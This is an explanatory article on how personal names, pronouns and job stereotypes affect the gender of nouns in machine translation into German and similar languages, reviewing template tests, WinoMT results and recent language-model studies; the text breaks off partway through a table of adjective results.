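# How personal names affect machine translation into German and other inflected languages

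## Why does a name force a translator into German to choose a gender?

Name bias in machine translation is a systematic difference between translations caused only by the personal name in the sentence. An example is when changing "James" to "Alice" in an English sentence changes more than the name in the translation. Most research on the subject deals with gender, because many languages, including German, mark a person as male or female in places where English does not.

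*Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2022) illustrates the problem with the sentence "[name] is a Royal Designer". In German, a man is "ein königlicher Designer" and a woman is "eine königliche Designerin", so the article, adjective and noun all change. The English wording is the same for both, so the translator needs another clue to the person's gender, and often the name is the only one. Gender-fair spellings such as "Designer*in" avoid specifying a gender, but they are not yet the usual choice.

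### Gender, agreement and case

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must match. German has three classes: masculine, feminine and neuter. For things, the class has nothing to do with sex: "die Brücke" (the bridge) is feminine and "der Tisch" (the table) is masculine. For people, it mostly follows the person's gender, though "das Mädchen" (the girl) is neuter. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in texts and translations, follows a European Parliament report in grouping languages by how they mark gender. Finnish and Hungarian nouns and pronouns have no gender. English nouns mostly have none either, but "he" and "she" do. In languages such as German and Italian, nouns, pronouns, articles and adjectives all show gender.

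Agreement is the rule that articles, adjectives and nouns describing a person take matching forms. It does not force a choice of gender in every German sentence. "Taylor is happy" is "Taylor ist glücklich", since a German adjective standing alone after the verb has no ending, whereas an Italian translator must pick "contento" or "contenta". In German, the need to choose usually comes from a noun for what the person is or does.

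Most such nouns form their feminine with -in, often with a change of vowel, so "Koch" (cook) becomes "Köchin" and "Arzt" (doctor) becomes "Ärztin". Nübling and Rosar (2025) describe the suffix as highly productive in their study of it, *Ist sie Anfänger oder Anfängerin?* ("Is she a beginner (masculine) or a beginner (feminine)?"), and it also attaches to recent loanwords, as in "Influencerin". But "Flüchtling" (refugee), "Mensch" (human being) and "Person" take no -in, so a translator doesn't have to choose a gender for "Taylor is a refugee". Nouns formed from adjectives show gender through the article and their own endings instead, so "ein Kranker" is a sick man and "eine Kranke" is a sick woman.

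Case complicates this. Case is the marking of a word's role in the sentence by its form, and German has four:

| Case | Typical role | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | subject | der königliche Designer | die königliche Designerin |
| Accusative | direct object | den königlichen Designer | die königliche Designerin |
| Dative | indirect object | dem königlichen Designer | der königlichen Designerin |
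| Genitive | possessor | des königlichen Designers | der königlichen Designerin |

"Der" is the masculine article for a subject, the feminine article for an indirect object or a possessor, and the genitive plural article for every gender, as in "die Arbeit der Designer" ("the work of the designers"). The adjective "königlichen" also appears in both columns, so a reader who does not know the case can tell the gender in every row only from the noun. Nouns like "Kranker" are less helpful, because "der Kranke" is "the sick man" but "der Kranken" can mean "to the sick woman", "of the sick woman" or "of the sick people".

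The same ambiguity led Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) to leave German out of an experiment in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*. The experiment inferred a model's choice of gender from the article it was about to write. This was possible with French "le" and "la" and with the Italian and Spanish articles, but a German article on its own does not show the gender.

### What the source sentence gives away

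"She is an engineer" translates into German with the feminine noun "Ingenieurin", because "she" is an explicit gender cue, a source word that states gender. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (Saunders and Olsen, 2023) contrasts this with "Taylor is an engineer", where both the masculine "Ingenieur" and the feminine "Ingenieurin" are possible. "Taylor" is at most a name cue, which suggests a gender without stating it. A sentence is gender-ambiguous input when it does not settle the gender that the target language must express. Saunders and Olsen count a sentence with a name and no other cue as gender-ambiguous, even if the name is "Gloria".

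Their reasons are practical. "Andrea" is a man's name in some countries and a woman's in others. "James" is both a first name and a surname. The gender associated with a name can shift over the decades, and a system seldom knows when a text was written. Even a full name can fit both a man and a woman: the actor Taylor Lautner's wife is also called Taylor, and she took his surname. Wang and colleagues assume the opposite, that a system needs to estimate the gender of a name to translate correctly, though they concede in a footnote that the guess will never be perfect without outside information.

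Those who build tools for the field are mostly cautious about inferring gender from names. Rescigno and colleagues tell annotators to label names in English as ambiguous unless they belong to well-known public figures whose gender can be verified from outside sources. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring translations without a human reference, sorts gender cues into twelve kinds. The explicit ones include pronouns, kinship words ("mother"), pairs such as "actor" and "actress", and titles ("Mr.", "Ms."). The ambiguous ones include job nouns, words like "colleague", and names from which nobody can reliably infer a gender, such as "Alex" and "Sam". The name "Gloria" has no obvious place in this scheme. It is not listed as an explicit cue and does not quite fit the description of ambiguous names, yet most tests of name bias rely on names like it.

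Pronouns can also mislead, because it may be unclear which expressions refer to the same person, a relation called coreference. In "The nurse finished his work", "his" most naturally refers to the nurse, who would then be a man. But Saunders and Olsen point out that if the previous sentence was "The technician left early", "his" may refer to the technician. A system that translates one sentence at a time doesn't have that context.

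Saunders and Olsen counted names and gendered pronouns in two large collections of English sentences with German translations. Their search for names found a match in 27% of lines from the European Parliament and 13.2% of lines from film subtitles, but some matches were countries or organisations. Going by their hand-checked samples, about a third of the parliamentary matches and four fifths of the subtitle matches were people, so roughly 9% and 11% of lines contain a personal name. "He", "she" and their other forms occurred in 3.6% and 11.3% of lines. Only about 2% of lines in either collection had both a match and a pronoun, so most lines that name a person have no such pronoun.

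### The generic masculine

German writers conventionally use the masculine noun for people whose gender they do not know or do not care to mention, as in "die Studenten" for students of any gender. German speakers have argued about this convention, called the generic masculine, for decades. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025) summarise the dispute in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, a study of the convention in press texts. Some linguists hold that the masculine form is neutral in itself, the unmarked member of the masculine-feminine pair. Others deny that it refers neutrally at all. Many psychological experiments partly support the second view, because readers connect such forms more quickly and easily with men than with women. Defenders of the convention reply that the experiments tested untypical sentences.

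Müller-Spitzer and colleagues had two annotators label occurrences of 21 nouns in magazine and news agency texts from 2006 to 2020, and kept the 6,195 on which the two agreed. Of the masculine forms of "Bürger" (citizen), 99% covered people of any gender, compared with 3% for "Präsident" (president). These generic uses were mostly in the plural and in phrases without a definite article, which makes them very different from a sentence about one named person.

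German writers rarely use the masculine as a neutral form for a named woman, although there is a good case for doing so. In "Anna ist Anfänger" ("Anna is a beginner"), the noun describes someone whose gender the subject has already made clear and does not pick anybody out, so if the masculine is neutral anywhere, it should be neutral there. But in a corpus of German web pages, much of it unedited forum talk, Nübling and Rosar found that writers used the feminine noun in 98% of 18,109 sentences with a female subject. The figure was 99.2% where the subject was a personal name and 97.1% where it was "sie" (she).

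The nouns that stay masculine for women are concentrated in certain words and phrases. "Offizier" stayed masculine in 35 of 53 cases, and set phrases such as "kein Freund von etwas sein" (not to be fond of something) resist the feminine suffix. The Duden grammar, a standard reference work, permits the masculine for job titles without an article but adds that many consider this dated. East German usage was looser. Nübling and Rosar report an earlier study which found that about a quarter of such nouns stayed masculine in the ruling party's newspaper between 1946 and 1990. They also cite an experiment in which readers rated "Anton ist Pilot. Maria auch" ("Anton is a pilot. So is Maria") 4.55 out of 7, against 5.87 when both people were men. The reverse, "Maria ist Pilotin. Anton auch", still earned 3.91, although "Pilotin" is not neutral, so readers' tolerance of a masculine noun for Maria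 does not by itself show that "Pilot" is neutral.

The corpus search is limited because it looked for subjects that software had tagged as feminine, which will favour "Anna" over "Kim". But for women whose names German readers recognise as women's, the evidence that the generic masculine does not cover them is about as firm as usage data get. Saunders and Olsen reach a similar position by a different argument. A job noun may refer to nobody in particular, but whoever writes a name normally has a specific person in mind, real or fictional, and readers expect the words about that person to match that person's gender.

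### How a system arrives at a form

A translation system is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and it learns from examples instead of grammar rules. The classic training material is English sentences paired with human translations into German. In training, the network predicts the German one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and after each attempt the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. The trained system also translates new sentences word by word, choosing each word based on the English sentence and the German already written. A dedicated system such as OPUS-MT or NLLB-200 is built only to translate, and has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The large language models that now lead the field generally have only the decoder. They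 first learn to continue text, using enormous amounts of it, mostly in one language at a time, and they translate when instructed to. Developers can then train them further on paired texts and translation instructions, as they did with the Tower models that *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) compares with older dedicated systems.

The newer design, the language model, did not by itself improve the handling of gender. In one comparison, on a standard set of English sentences with "he" or "she" translated into Italian, the best language model gave 58.6% of the job nouns the right gender, and the best encoder-decoder system 60.9%. The language models had seven billion parameters each, which is small by 2026 standards.

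Because the system writes word by word, it chooses a gender in the designer sentence when it writes the article "eine", before it reaches "königliche" and "Designerin". The later words usually agree with the article. Manna and colleagues found that article and noun agreed in 97% to 100% of the translations they checked. Agreement can still fail. From "He wants to be an excellent dancer", a research system in Wang and colleagues' study produced "ein hervorragende Tänzer", in which the article and noun are masculine but the adjective lacks its masculine ending.

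### The masculine default

When the source does not indicate gender, translation systems mostly use the masculine, a tendency called the masculine default. In *Building Bridges*, Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher (2024) gave eight systems, including Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4, a list of 115 English nouns for people, each without context. Between 93% and 96% of the German singulars were masculine. When given whole passages, DeepL and GPT-3.5 still produced masculine forms in about 85% of cases.

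Manna and colleagues measured the default gender in newer models. They took English sentences about people in various jobs, replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and counted the genders in the translations. In German, three models trained specially for translation used the masculine in 69% to 89% of the cases where they used a masculine or feminine form. TowerPlus had the highest rate, yet it was also the best at following "he" and "she" when those words were present.

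The masculine default and the generic masculine can look identical. Many German writers would use "der Berater" for "the counsellor", so a system that does the same has not necessarily made a mistake. But the generic masculine is a convention that writers apply to people of unknown or mixed gender, while the default is a statistical pattern that a system has learned from its training texts, in which men appear more often. The default also has exceptions that the convention would not produce. The few feminine forms in Lardelli and colleagues' results were mainly for jobs like "secretary" and "kindergarten teacher", whereas a writer who used the masculine generically would use it for those jobs too.

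German usage calls for a feminine noun when referring to a woman named "Gloria", so a masculine noun there is an error, not a generic masculine.

### What a name can change

Wang and colleagues gave a research system from 2019 the sentence "She is the developer of the company", and it correctly wrote "die Entwicklerin". When they replaced "She" with "Gloria", it wrote "der Entwickler". It kept the name unchanged but used the masculine form for the words describing her. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite mistake much less often. In one case, Reggie, who wants to be an excellent dancer, became "eine hervorragende Tänzerin".

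A translation system can also damage the name itself. Names should normally pass unchanged between English and German, but a system may misspell a name, translate it as an ordinary word, or drop it. The risk is greater when the target language routinely changes names, either by writing them in another script, as Chinese does, or by adding case endings, as Slavic languages do. These errors count as name bias only when they affect some groups' names more than others.

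The remaining effect is on tone, not grammar. Many English words can be praise or blame, and a translator has to decide which. When Wang and colleagues had a commercial system translate "Alice's speech is very sensational" into Chinese, it chose a word for "sensational" that means "appalling". For James's speech, it chose one that means "startling". Likewise, "concocted" a plan became "fabricated" for Alice and "formulated" for James. A German reader who knows Gloria will notice the masculine "der Entwickler" at once, but someone who reads only the sentence about Alice has no reason to suspect that James would have been described more favourably.

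## How is name bias measured, and what did the first test find?

The sentences about Gloria and Alice show that a name can change a translation, but not how often this happens. Researchers measure that with a template test, which puts many names into the same sentence so that only the name varies. If a system writes "Kunsthändler" for "James is an art dealer" and "Kunsthändlerin" for "Alice is an art dealer", the name caused the difference. Earlier tests of gender in translation had mostly varied the pronoun, to check whether the translation matched its gender, but Wang and colleagues replaced the pronouns with names.

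One pair of names is not enough, because names differ in more than gender. "Alice" and "James" also differ in how often they occur in the training texts and in which words appear near them, and some names are also ordinary words. With a hundred names for each gender, these differences mostly average out, unless they correlate with gender, for instance if women's names are rarer in the training texts overall. A template test can therefore show that systems treat women's names differently, but not why.

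### The procedure

Wang and colleagues wrote 30 templates, adapted from Wikipedia sentences. Each has a slot for a name and contains one noun whose German form depends on the person's gender. In "[name] is a citizen of St. Gallen and Neunkirch", for example, "citizen" becomes "Staatsbürger" for a man and "Staatsbürgerin" for a woman. Other templates describe a physicist, a bus driver, a referee, a poet, a carer and a warrior. Two of the sentences appear twice in the published list, so only 28 are distinct.

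Before trying any names, they filled the slot with "he" and then with "she", and dropped every template whose noun was translated the same way both times. They did this because some systems translated "teacher" as "Lehrerin" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Such a system would appear to get the gender right for every woman's name and wrong for every man's, even though the name had no effect on the translation.

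The filter limits the test to the effect of names, but it also makes the systems look better than they are. A system that writes the masculine "Physiker" even for "she" will also write it for Gloria, but the filter removes that template, so the error with Gloria is not counted. The scores for women's names therefore show how often a system chose the feminine among only the nouns it was able to make feminine. Wang and colleagues do not report how many templates remained.

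The researchers used US birth records to classify names by gender. A name counted as female if more than three times as many girls as boys had received it and the difference was over 100. The same rule in reverse applied to male names. A name given to 500 girls and 100 boys would count as female, while one given to 250 girls and 100 boys would be excluded. The researchers then drew 100 names at random from the 1,000 most common names of each gender. The women's list included Gloria, Charlotte and Adalynn, and the men's list included James, Kermit and Trevon.

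They also tested 200 full names from ParaCrawl, a large collection of translated web pages. Half were women's names and half were men's, based on the gender of the first name in the birth records used earlier. They left out surnames on their own because a surname seldom indicates gender.

The last step was to run every sentence through a translation system and check the gender of the one noun. Accuracy for women's names is the share of translations with the feminine noun, accuracy for men's names is the share with the masculine noun, and the gap is the difference between the two.

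Suppose that 25 templates survive the filter. A hundred women's names then make 2,500 sentences. If 2,100 of the translations have the feminine noun, accuracy for women is 2,100 ÷ 2,500 = 0.84. If 2,450 of the 2,500 sentences with men's names have the masculine noun, accuracy for men is 0.98, and the gap is 14 percentage points. The system makes 400 errors with women's names and 50 with men's, so it errs eight times as often with women's names. The number 25 is invented, but the two accuracies are those of a real commercial system.

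The gap means little without the accuracy for each gender, because a system that chose between masculine and feminine nouns at random would score about 0.5 for both genders and have no gap.

### Results for German

Wang and colleagues tested eight systems that translate into German. Three were the commercial systems Google Translate, Bing Translator and Amazon's AWS translate, which they label A, B and C without disclosing which is which. Three were research systems that anyone could download, and the team trained the other two. Most of the research systems were transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current translation systems and language models, and one was a convolutional network, an older design. The last column of the table gives BLEU, a standard quality score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

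| System | Men, full names | Women, full names | Men, first names | Women, first names | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial A | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.84 | – |
| Commercial B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.84 | – |
| Commercial C | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.58 | – |
| Transformer, 2019 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 42.7 |
| Transformer, 2016 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 37.0 |
| Own transformer, 5.9 million sentence pairs | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 38.1 |
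| Convolutional network, 2017 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 35.5 |
| Own transformer, 209,500 sentence pairs | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 19.8 |

Every system did worse on women's names. The three commercial systems scored 0.99 for men's full names and between 0.70 and 0.86 for women's. With first names only, the weakest of the three fell to 0.58 on women's names, so it used a masculine noun, or at least not the expected feminine one, for about four women in ten.

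The high scores for men are weak evidence that a system uses the name, because one with a strong masculine default will get nearly all men right without it. The smaller of the two home-made transformers did this, scoring 1.00 for men's first names and 0.00 for women's. Only the women's scores show whether the name affects the translation.

The convolutional network gave the strangest result. It used the feminine noun for only 6% of women's first names, even though the filter should have left only nouns that it made feminine after "she". So it had learned to use "Entwicklerin" with a feminine pronoun, but had hardly learned to use it with a name like "Gloria".

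### Men on the list of women

The full-name scores have a flaw that Wang and colleagues do not mention. About a dozen of the 100 people on the published list of women are men. The list includes the French writer Jean Cocteau, the British politician Robin Cook and the Japanese film director Akira Kurosawa, because Jean, Robin and Akira are girls' names according to American birth data. The racing driver Niki Lauda and the former Irish prime minister Bertie Ahern are also on it. A system that used the masculine "Autor" for Lauda was therefore marked wrong, even though the gender was correct.

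A system that got every one of these people right would have scored only about 0.88 for women's full names. Commercial systems A and B scored 0.86, so most of their apparent errors on these names could be labeling errors. The men's list also contains fragments that probably come from women's names: "Park Geun", from the former South Korean president Park Geun-hye, and "El Saadawi", from the Egyptian writer Nawal El Saadawi.

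Many of the other full names also belong to famous people, such as Toni Morrison, Rosa Luxemburg and Ernest Hemingway. A system may assign these people the correct gender because their names appeared often in its training texts, even if it cannot infer gender from an unfamiliar name.

Neither problem affects first names, because "Jean" on its own doesn't refer to a particular person. First names are therefore better evidence, and they still show a gap of 14 or 15 points for the two best commercial systems and 41 points for the third.

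### French, and the smallest gap

The same test in French found a similar but milder bias. The three commercial systems scored between 0.82 and 0.89 for women's full names and between 0.80 and 0.89 for their first names, compared with 0.96 or more for men. System C scored 0.86 for women's first names in French, compared with 0.58 in German, if the letters stand for the same companies in both languages. The research systems again did worse. Of two French systems from 2014, a transformer scored 0.62 for women's first names and a convolutional network scored 0.31.

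Wang and colleagues write that the gap between men's and women's names was never smaller than 13.7 points, which fits the German results but not the French ones in the same table. French system B scored 0.96 for men's first names and 0.89 for women's, a gap of about 7 points, and its gap for full names was about 10. They also write that all systems did better with full names than with first names, but for women's names this is true only in German. In French, system B did equally well with both, while system C and a small home-made system did better with first names.

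The main finding still holds, since every system in both languages favoured men. But the best system of 2022 was about twice as close to equal treatment as the paper's text suggests.

The two languages are not strictly comparable, because the French test used fewer nouns. Seven of the 30 templates have no French pair in the published list; the stated reason is that some words have no separate masculine and feminine forms. The test checked only gender, so a wrong translation could still pass. For example, the French pair listed for the executive director of a university's College of Arts is "réalisateur" and "réalisatrice", which mean a film director.

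### General quality is a poor guide

Buyers choosing a translation system usually look at a general quality score, and a better score does bring fairer treatment of names, up to a point. Among the German research systems, the one with the highest BLEU score was also the best with women's names, and the one with the lowest was the worst.

For the systems in between, the ranking by BLEU score doesn't match the ranking on names. The larger home-made transformer had a slightly higher BLEU score than the 2016 transformer, 38.1 against 37.0, but got 26% of women's first names right, against 52%. The convolutional network was 1.5 BLEU points behind the 2016 transformer and scored 0.06.

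BLEU barely reflects gender errors. A wrong gender usually changes only an article and an ending, and few sentences in a test set name a woman and say what she does. Because BLEU pools matches over the whole set, a system can get the gender wrong in nearly all of those sentences with almost no effect on its score. Wang and colleagues' attempted remedy raised one system's accuracy for women's full names from 0.51 to 0.79, but its BLEU score rose only from 38.1 to 38.3.

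### How far the test can be trusted

The gender labels are the most debatable part. Under the three-to-one rule, a name can count as female even if nearly a quarter of the people with that name are male, and any system that uses the masculine for it is then counted as wrong. The women's list includes "Lou" and "Dominique", and the men's list includes "Quinn", "Jaime" and "Sam". Jang and colleagues class "Sam" as ambiguous. Saunders and Olsen, who object to inferring gender from names at all, would also reject the labels for "Gloria" and "James". Wang and colleagues concede that a test with two genders cannot adequately represent non-binary people.

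Even so, doubtful names cannot explain the results. There are only a handful of them, they occur on both lists, and it would take dozens to produce a 41-point gap.

It matters more that the first names are American. A German publisher would want to know how a system treats "Heike" and "Uwe", but neither name is on the lists. Some of the names are also English words or places, such as "Joy", "Amber", "August" and "Cleveland", so a system may not treat "August is the owner of the group" as a sentence about a person.

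The averages also don't show how the errors are spread across names. A score of 0.84 could mean that a system always gets the gender wrong for 16 of the 100 women's names and never for the other 84, or that it sometimes gets it wrong for all 100, depending on the job. In the first case, a woman called Charlotte may always get the feminine form while one called Ila always gets the masculine. Wang and colleagues publish no results for individual names or nouns, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

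Testing 100 names in 25 templates gives 2,500 results, but they are not independent, because a system that misreads a name in one sentence is likely to misread it in the next. If the system read each name either always correctly or always incorrectly, the score of 0.84 would rest on only 100 independent observations. Its 95% margin of error would then be 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 100), or about 7 percentage points either way. With that margin, the difference between 0.84 for first names and 0.86 for full names could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 0.84 for women and 0.98 for men is much too large to be plausibly due to chance.

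A smaller worry is that the test checks only a single noun. It would pass the sentence about the dancer in which the adjective lacked its masculine ending, because "Tänzer" is the right noun for a man. But Wang and colleagues looked through their translations and found that when the noun was right, the words around it mostly were too. This agrees with the later finding by Manna and colleagues that article and noun almost always match.

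The sentences are short and sometimes absurd. One template combined with a name from the list of full names gives "In 2008, Prime Minister Ella Fitzgerald visited Berlin", twelve years after the singer's death. The sentences also lack context. This is realistic for a system that translates one sentence at a time, since Saunders and Olsen found that few lines with a name also contain "he" or "she". But a system that reads a whole article will often find a pronoun nearby, so the test is harder for it than ordinary translation.

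### Later tests of names

Nobody appears to have rerun the German test on systems from 2025 or 2026. The figures above describe commercial systems from 2022 and research systems that were mostly several years old by then, so they don't measure how large language models handle "Gloria" today.

The closest thing to a follow-up is a study of Ukrainian, which marks gender on nouns and adjectives much as German does. *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models* (Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica, 2026) put 81 job nouns into sentences such as "Anne is a [job]" and "Tom is a [job]", and two Ukrainian speakers judged the gender of every translation. OPUS-MT used the feminine for Anne in 11 of 81 sentences and the masculine for Tom in 74. mBART, a larger system from 2020, used the feminine for Anne in 34 and the masculine for Tom in 74.

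They also tried "Jessie", a name that Americans have given to girls and boys in similar numbers. OPUS-MT used a non-masculine form for Jessie in 9 of 81 sentences when Jessie was "poor" and in 11 when Jessie was "nice". That is about as often as it used the feminine for Anne in the plainest sentence, so the name "Anne" hardly affected its choice of gender there. When Anne was "experienced", the number of feminine translations rose to 30 for OPUS-MT and to 47 for mBART. This may be partly because the adjective gives Ukrainian a second word that can mark gender.

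These scores are lower than most of the German ones, but the comparison is unfair to the Ukrainian systems. Ivanovs and colleagues did not first remove nouns that stay masculine even after "she", so their result mixes the effect of the name with the effect of the noun. They describe the masculine as the default for job titles in Ukrainian, so a masculine noun for Anne is less clearly an error than it would be in German. They also used only one woman's name and one man's, so the result could partly reflect the name "Anne" itself, which the systems spelled in two different ways.

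Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, added names to sentences in which a pronoun already made the gender clear, as in "The mechanic Anne called to inform someone that she had completed the repair". They drew 128 translations of each sentence from OPUS-MT and another older system, M2M100, and measured how much the translations varied. Adding a name changed the amount of variation, although it added no new information about gender. OPUS-MT's French translations became more varied, while M2M100's Russian translations became less varied. Variation does not measure accuracy, so these results do not show whether the names improved the translations.

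Neither experiment used a large language model to translate. A test of how often such a model uses "Entwickler" for Gloria could reuse most of the 2022 design. Language models can translate the same sentence differently from one run to the next, so each sentence would need several runs to separate the effect of a name from random variation. The test would also need a rule for "Entwickler*in" and for neutral nouns such as "Lehrkraft" (teacher), which are neither the masculine nor the feminine form that the 2022 test looked for.

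## What happens when a name, a pronoun and a job stereotype disagree?

In their test, Wang and colleagues set each name only against the gender that a system associated with the job. Most research on gender in translation leaves out names and sets "he" or "she" against a job stereotype. Several of these pronoun tests date from 2025 and 2026, so they are the best evidence on which cue newer systems follow when two conflict.

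### A pronoun against a stereotype

Most of these tests use WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). They combined two older sets, Winogender and WinoBias, which tested how well software handles coreference. Each sentence mentions two people, usually by their jobs, and has one pronoun, which refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" means the doctor, so a German translator needs "die Ärztin". A system that follows the stereotype will write "der Arzt", which makes the doctor a man. According to US employment figures, about half of the sentences match the stereotype and half go against it.

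A reader can tell whom the pronoun refers to only from the meaning of the sentence. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) gives the example "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", where "he" is the physician. If the sentence ends "because he had good credentials", "he" is probably the secretary. People agree on whom the pronoun refers to about 95% of the time. A wrong gender in the translation can therefore mean that the system ignored the pronoun or that it linked the pronoun to the wrong person.

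Scoring is automatic. One program finds the German word that corresponds to "doctor", and another reads its grammatical gender. Two native speakers of each language checked 100 translations from every system. They agreed with the programs 87% of the time on average and with each other 90% of the time, so automatic scoring is nearly as reliable as scoring by a person.

| System, English to German, 2019 | Correct gender | Advantage for men (points) | Advantage for stereotypical jobs (points) |
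|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Amazon Translate | 62.4% | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| Google Translate | 59.4% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Research system, 2018 | 52.5% | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6% | 34.5 | 10.3 |

The advantage for men is a difference in F1, a score that, for women, combines the share of women who got a feminine noun with the share of feminine nouns that belonged to women. Stanovsky and colleagues also describe the last column as an F1 difference, but Kappl (2025) points out in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* that their published code uses accuracy instead.

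Microsoft's system was equally accurate for men and women, yet it depended on stereotypes more than any other system. This is possible because a system that gets female nurses and male doctors right, but male nurses and female doctors wrong, can make as many errors with men as with women. A small difference in accuracy between men and women is therefore weak evidence that a system uses the pronoun.

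### Minimal Pair Accuracy and Prior Bias

A system can also translate "nurse" correctly in a sentence with "she" without using the pronoun at all. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, dealt with this by scoring sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun. One of their sentences is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", and its partner has "he" instead. They tested Italian, but a German translation of the pair has the same four possible outcomes:

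| Noun after "she" | Noun after "he" | Correct sentences | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bibliothekarin | Bibliothekar | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Bibliothekarin | Bibliothekarin | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Bibliothekar | Bibliothekar | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Bibliothekar | Bibliothekarin | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Minimal Pair Accuracy is the share of pairs in which both translations have the right gender. A system that always uses the masculine gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. A system that chooses between the two genders at random for each sentence also gets half of the sentences right, and a quarter of the pairs. A system that gets 80% of pairs right must have used the feminine in at least 80% of the sentences with "she".

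The share of pairs resolved is much lower than ordinary accuracy. In Italian, mBART gave 60.9% of the WinoMT nouns the right gender but resolved only 38.5% of the pairs. OPUS-MT got 42.6% of the nouns right and resolved 6.1% of the pairs.

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna and colleagues use the term Prior Bias for the split between masculine and feminine nouns that a system produces when "they" replaces "he" or "she". If a system writes 1,300 masculine nouns and 200 feminine ones, its Prior Bias is 1,300 ÷ 1,500, or 87% masculine. The calculation leaves out translations in which the software detects no gender. Neither gender is wrong in these sentences, so Prior Bias measures a system's default rather than its accuracy.

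### English to German in 2026

*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* reports the most recent German figures. Manna and colleagues ran 1,582 pairs through five language models. Two of these, Llama2 and Gemma2, are general-purpose base models. TowerInstruct is Llama2 trained further for translation, and GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are translation models built on Gemma2.

| Model | Pairs resolved | Share of resolved pairs about jobs held mostly by men | Masculine nouns with "they" |
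|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 20.4% | 27.6% | 87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 46.5% | 43.4% | 77.2% |
| Gemma2 | 23.9% | 18.0% | 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 | 68.1% | 50.7% | 69.1% |
| TowerPlus | 79.9% | 51.7% | 89.4% |

Both base models resolved fewer pairs than random guessing would. The pairs they resolved were mostly about jobs like "housekeeper", where the stereotype favours the feminine after "she" and the masculine default helps after "he". With "mechanic", both the stereotype and the default favour the masculine, even after "she". Of the pairs about jobs held mostly by men, Gemma2 resolved about 70 and TowerPlus about 650.

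TowerPlus also made the best use of the pronoun and had the strongest masculine default in Italian, Spanish and French. In these languages, it resolved between 64.3% and 87.0% of pairs and used the masculine in about 90% of cases with "they".

The two results are compatible because they come from different sentences. As a simplified model, suppose a system adds up a score for each noun and writes the feminine if the total is above zero. "Nurse" adds 2 and "mechanic" subtracts 2. System A starts at −3, adds 6 for "she" and subtracts 6 for "he". System B starts at −1, a weaker masculine default, but it also gives the pronoun less weight, adding 2 for "she" and subtracting 2 for "he".

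| Sentence | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, "they" | −1, masculine | +1, feminine |
| mechanic, "they" | −5, masculine | −3, masculine |
| nurse, "she" | +5, feminine | +3, feminine |
| nurse, "he" | −7, masculine | −1, masculine |
| mechanic, "she" | +1, feminine | −1, masculine (wrong) |
| mechanic, "he" | −11, masculine | −5, masculine |

System A always uses the masculine when there is no cue, yet it resolves both pairs. System B looks more balanced without a cue but gets the female mechanic wrong. Real networks do not simply add up numbers like these, but Manna and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, as a masculine default that an explicit feminine cue can override. They support this explanation with an experiment that disabled small parts of the models.

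Further training can evidently strengthen or weaken the masculine default. In their earlier 2026 paper, Manna and colleagues found that the default in Italian was weaker in TowerInstruct (75.2% masculine) than in Llama2 (85.3%), and concluded that training on instructions reduces it. The German results support this for TowerInstruct and GemmaX2 but not for TowerPlus, whose default was slightly more masculine than that of the base model it shares with GemmaX2.

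In Italian, TowerInstruct was also more accurate than Llama2 for women (52.0% versus 23.3%) but less accurate for men (72.9% versus 80.8%).

These models have at most nine billion parameters, so the table does not show how the largest commercial models handle the same pairs. Manna and colleagues print one ChatGPT translation from July 2026, in which a housekeeper called "he" in English became the feminine "la governante" in Italian. A single sentence is weak evidence, and this one is a poor example because the masculine "il governante" usually means a ruler.

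### Adding an adjective

Some adjectives, like names, suggest a gender without stating it. Stanovsky and colleagues tested whether this weaker cue could reinforce the pronoun in WinoMT sentences by adding "pretty" before every woman's job and "handsome" before every man's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian, presumably because "pretty" made the feminine more likely and "handsome" the masculine.

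A German experiment casts doubt on that. In *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Troles and Schmid (2021) selected ten adjectives that language software associates with women, such as "brunette", "sassy" and "married", and ten that it associates with men, such as "eminent", "arrogant" and "grizzled". They added each adjective to the WinoBias sentences and translated the results with three commercial systems in July 2020. The table shows feminine nouns as a share of all masculine and feminine nouns.

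| System | No adjective | "Masculine" adjective | "Feminine" adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 41.7% | 44.6% | 49.5% |
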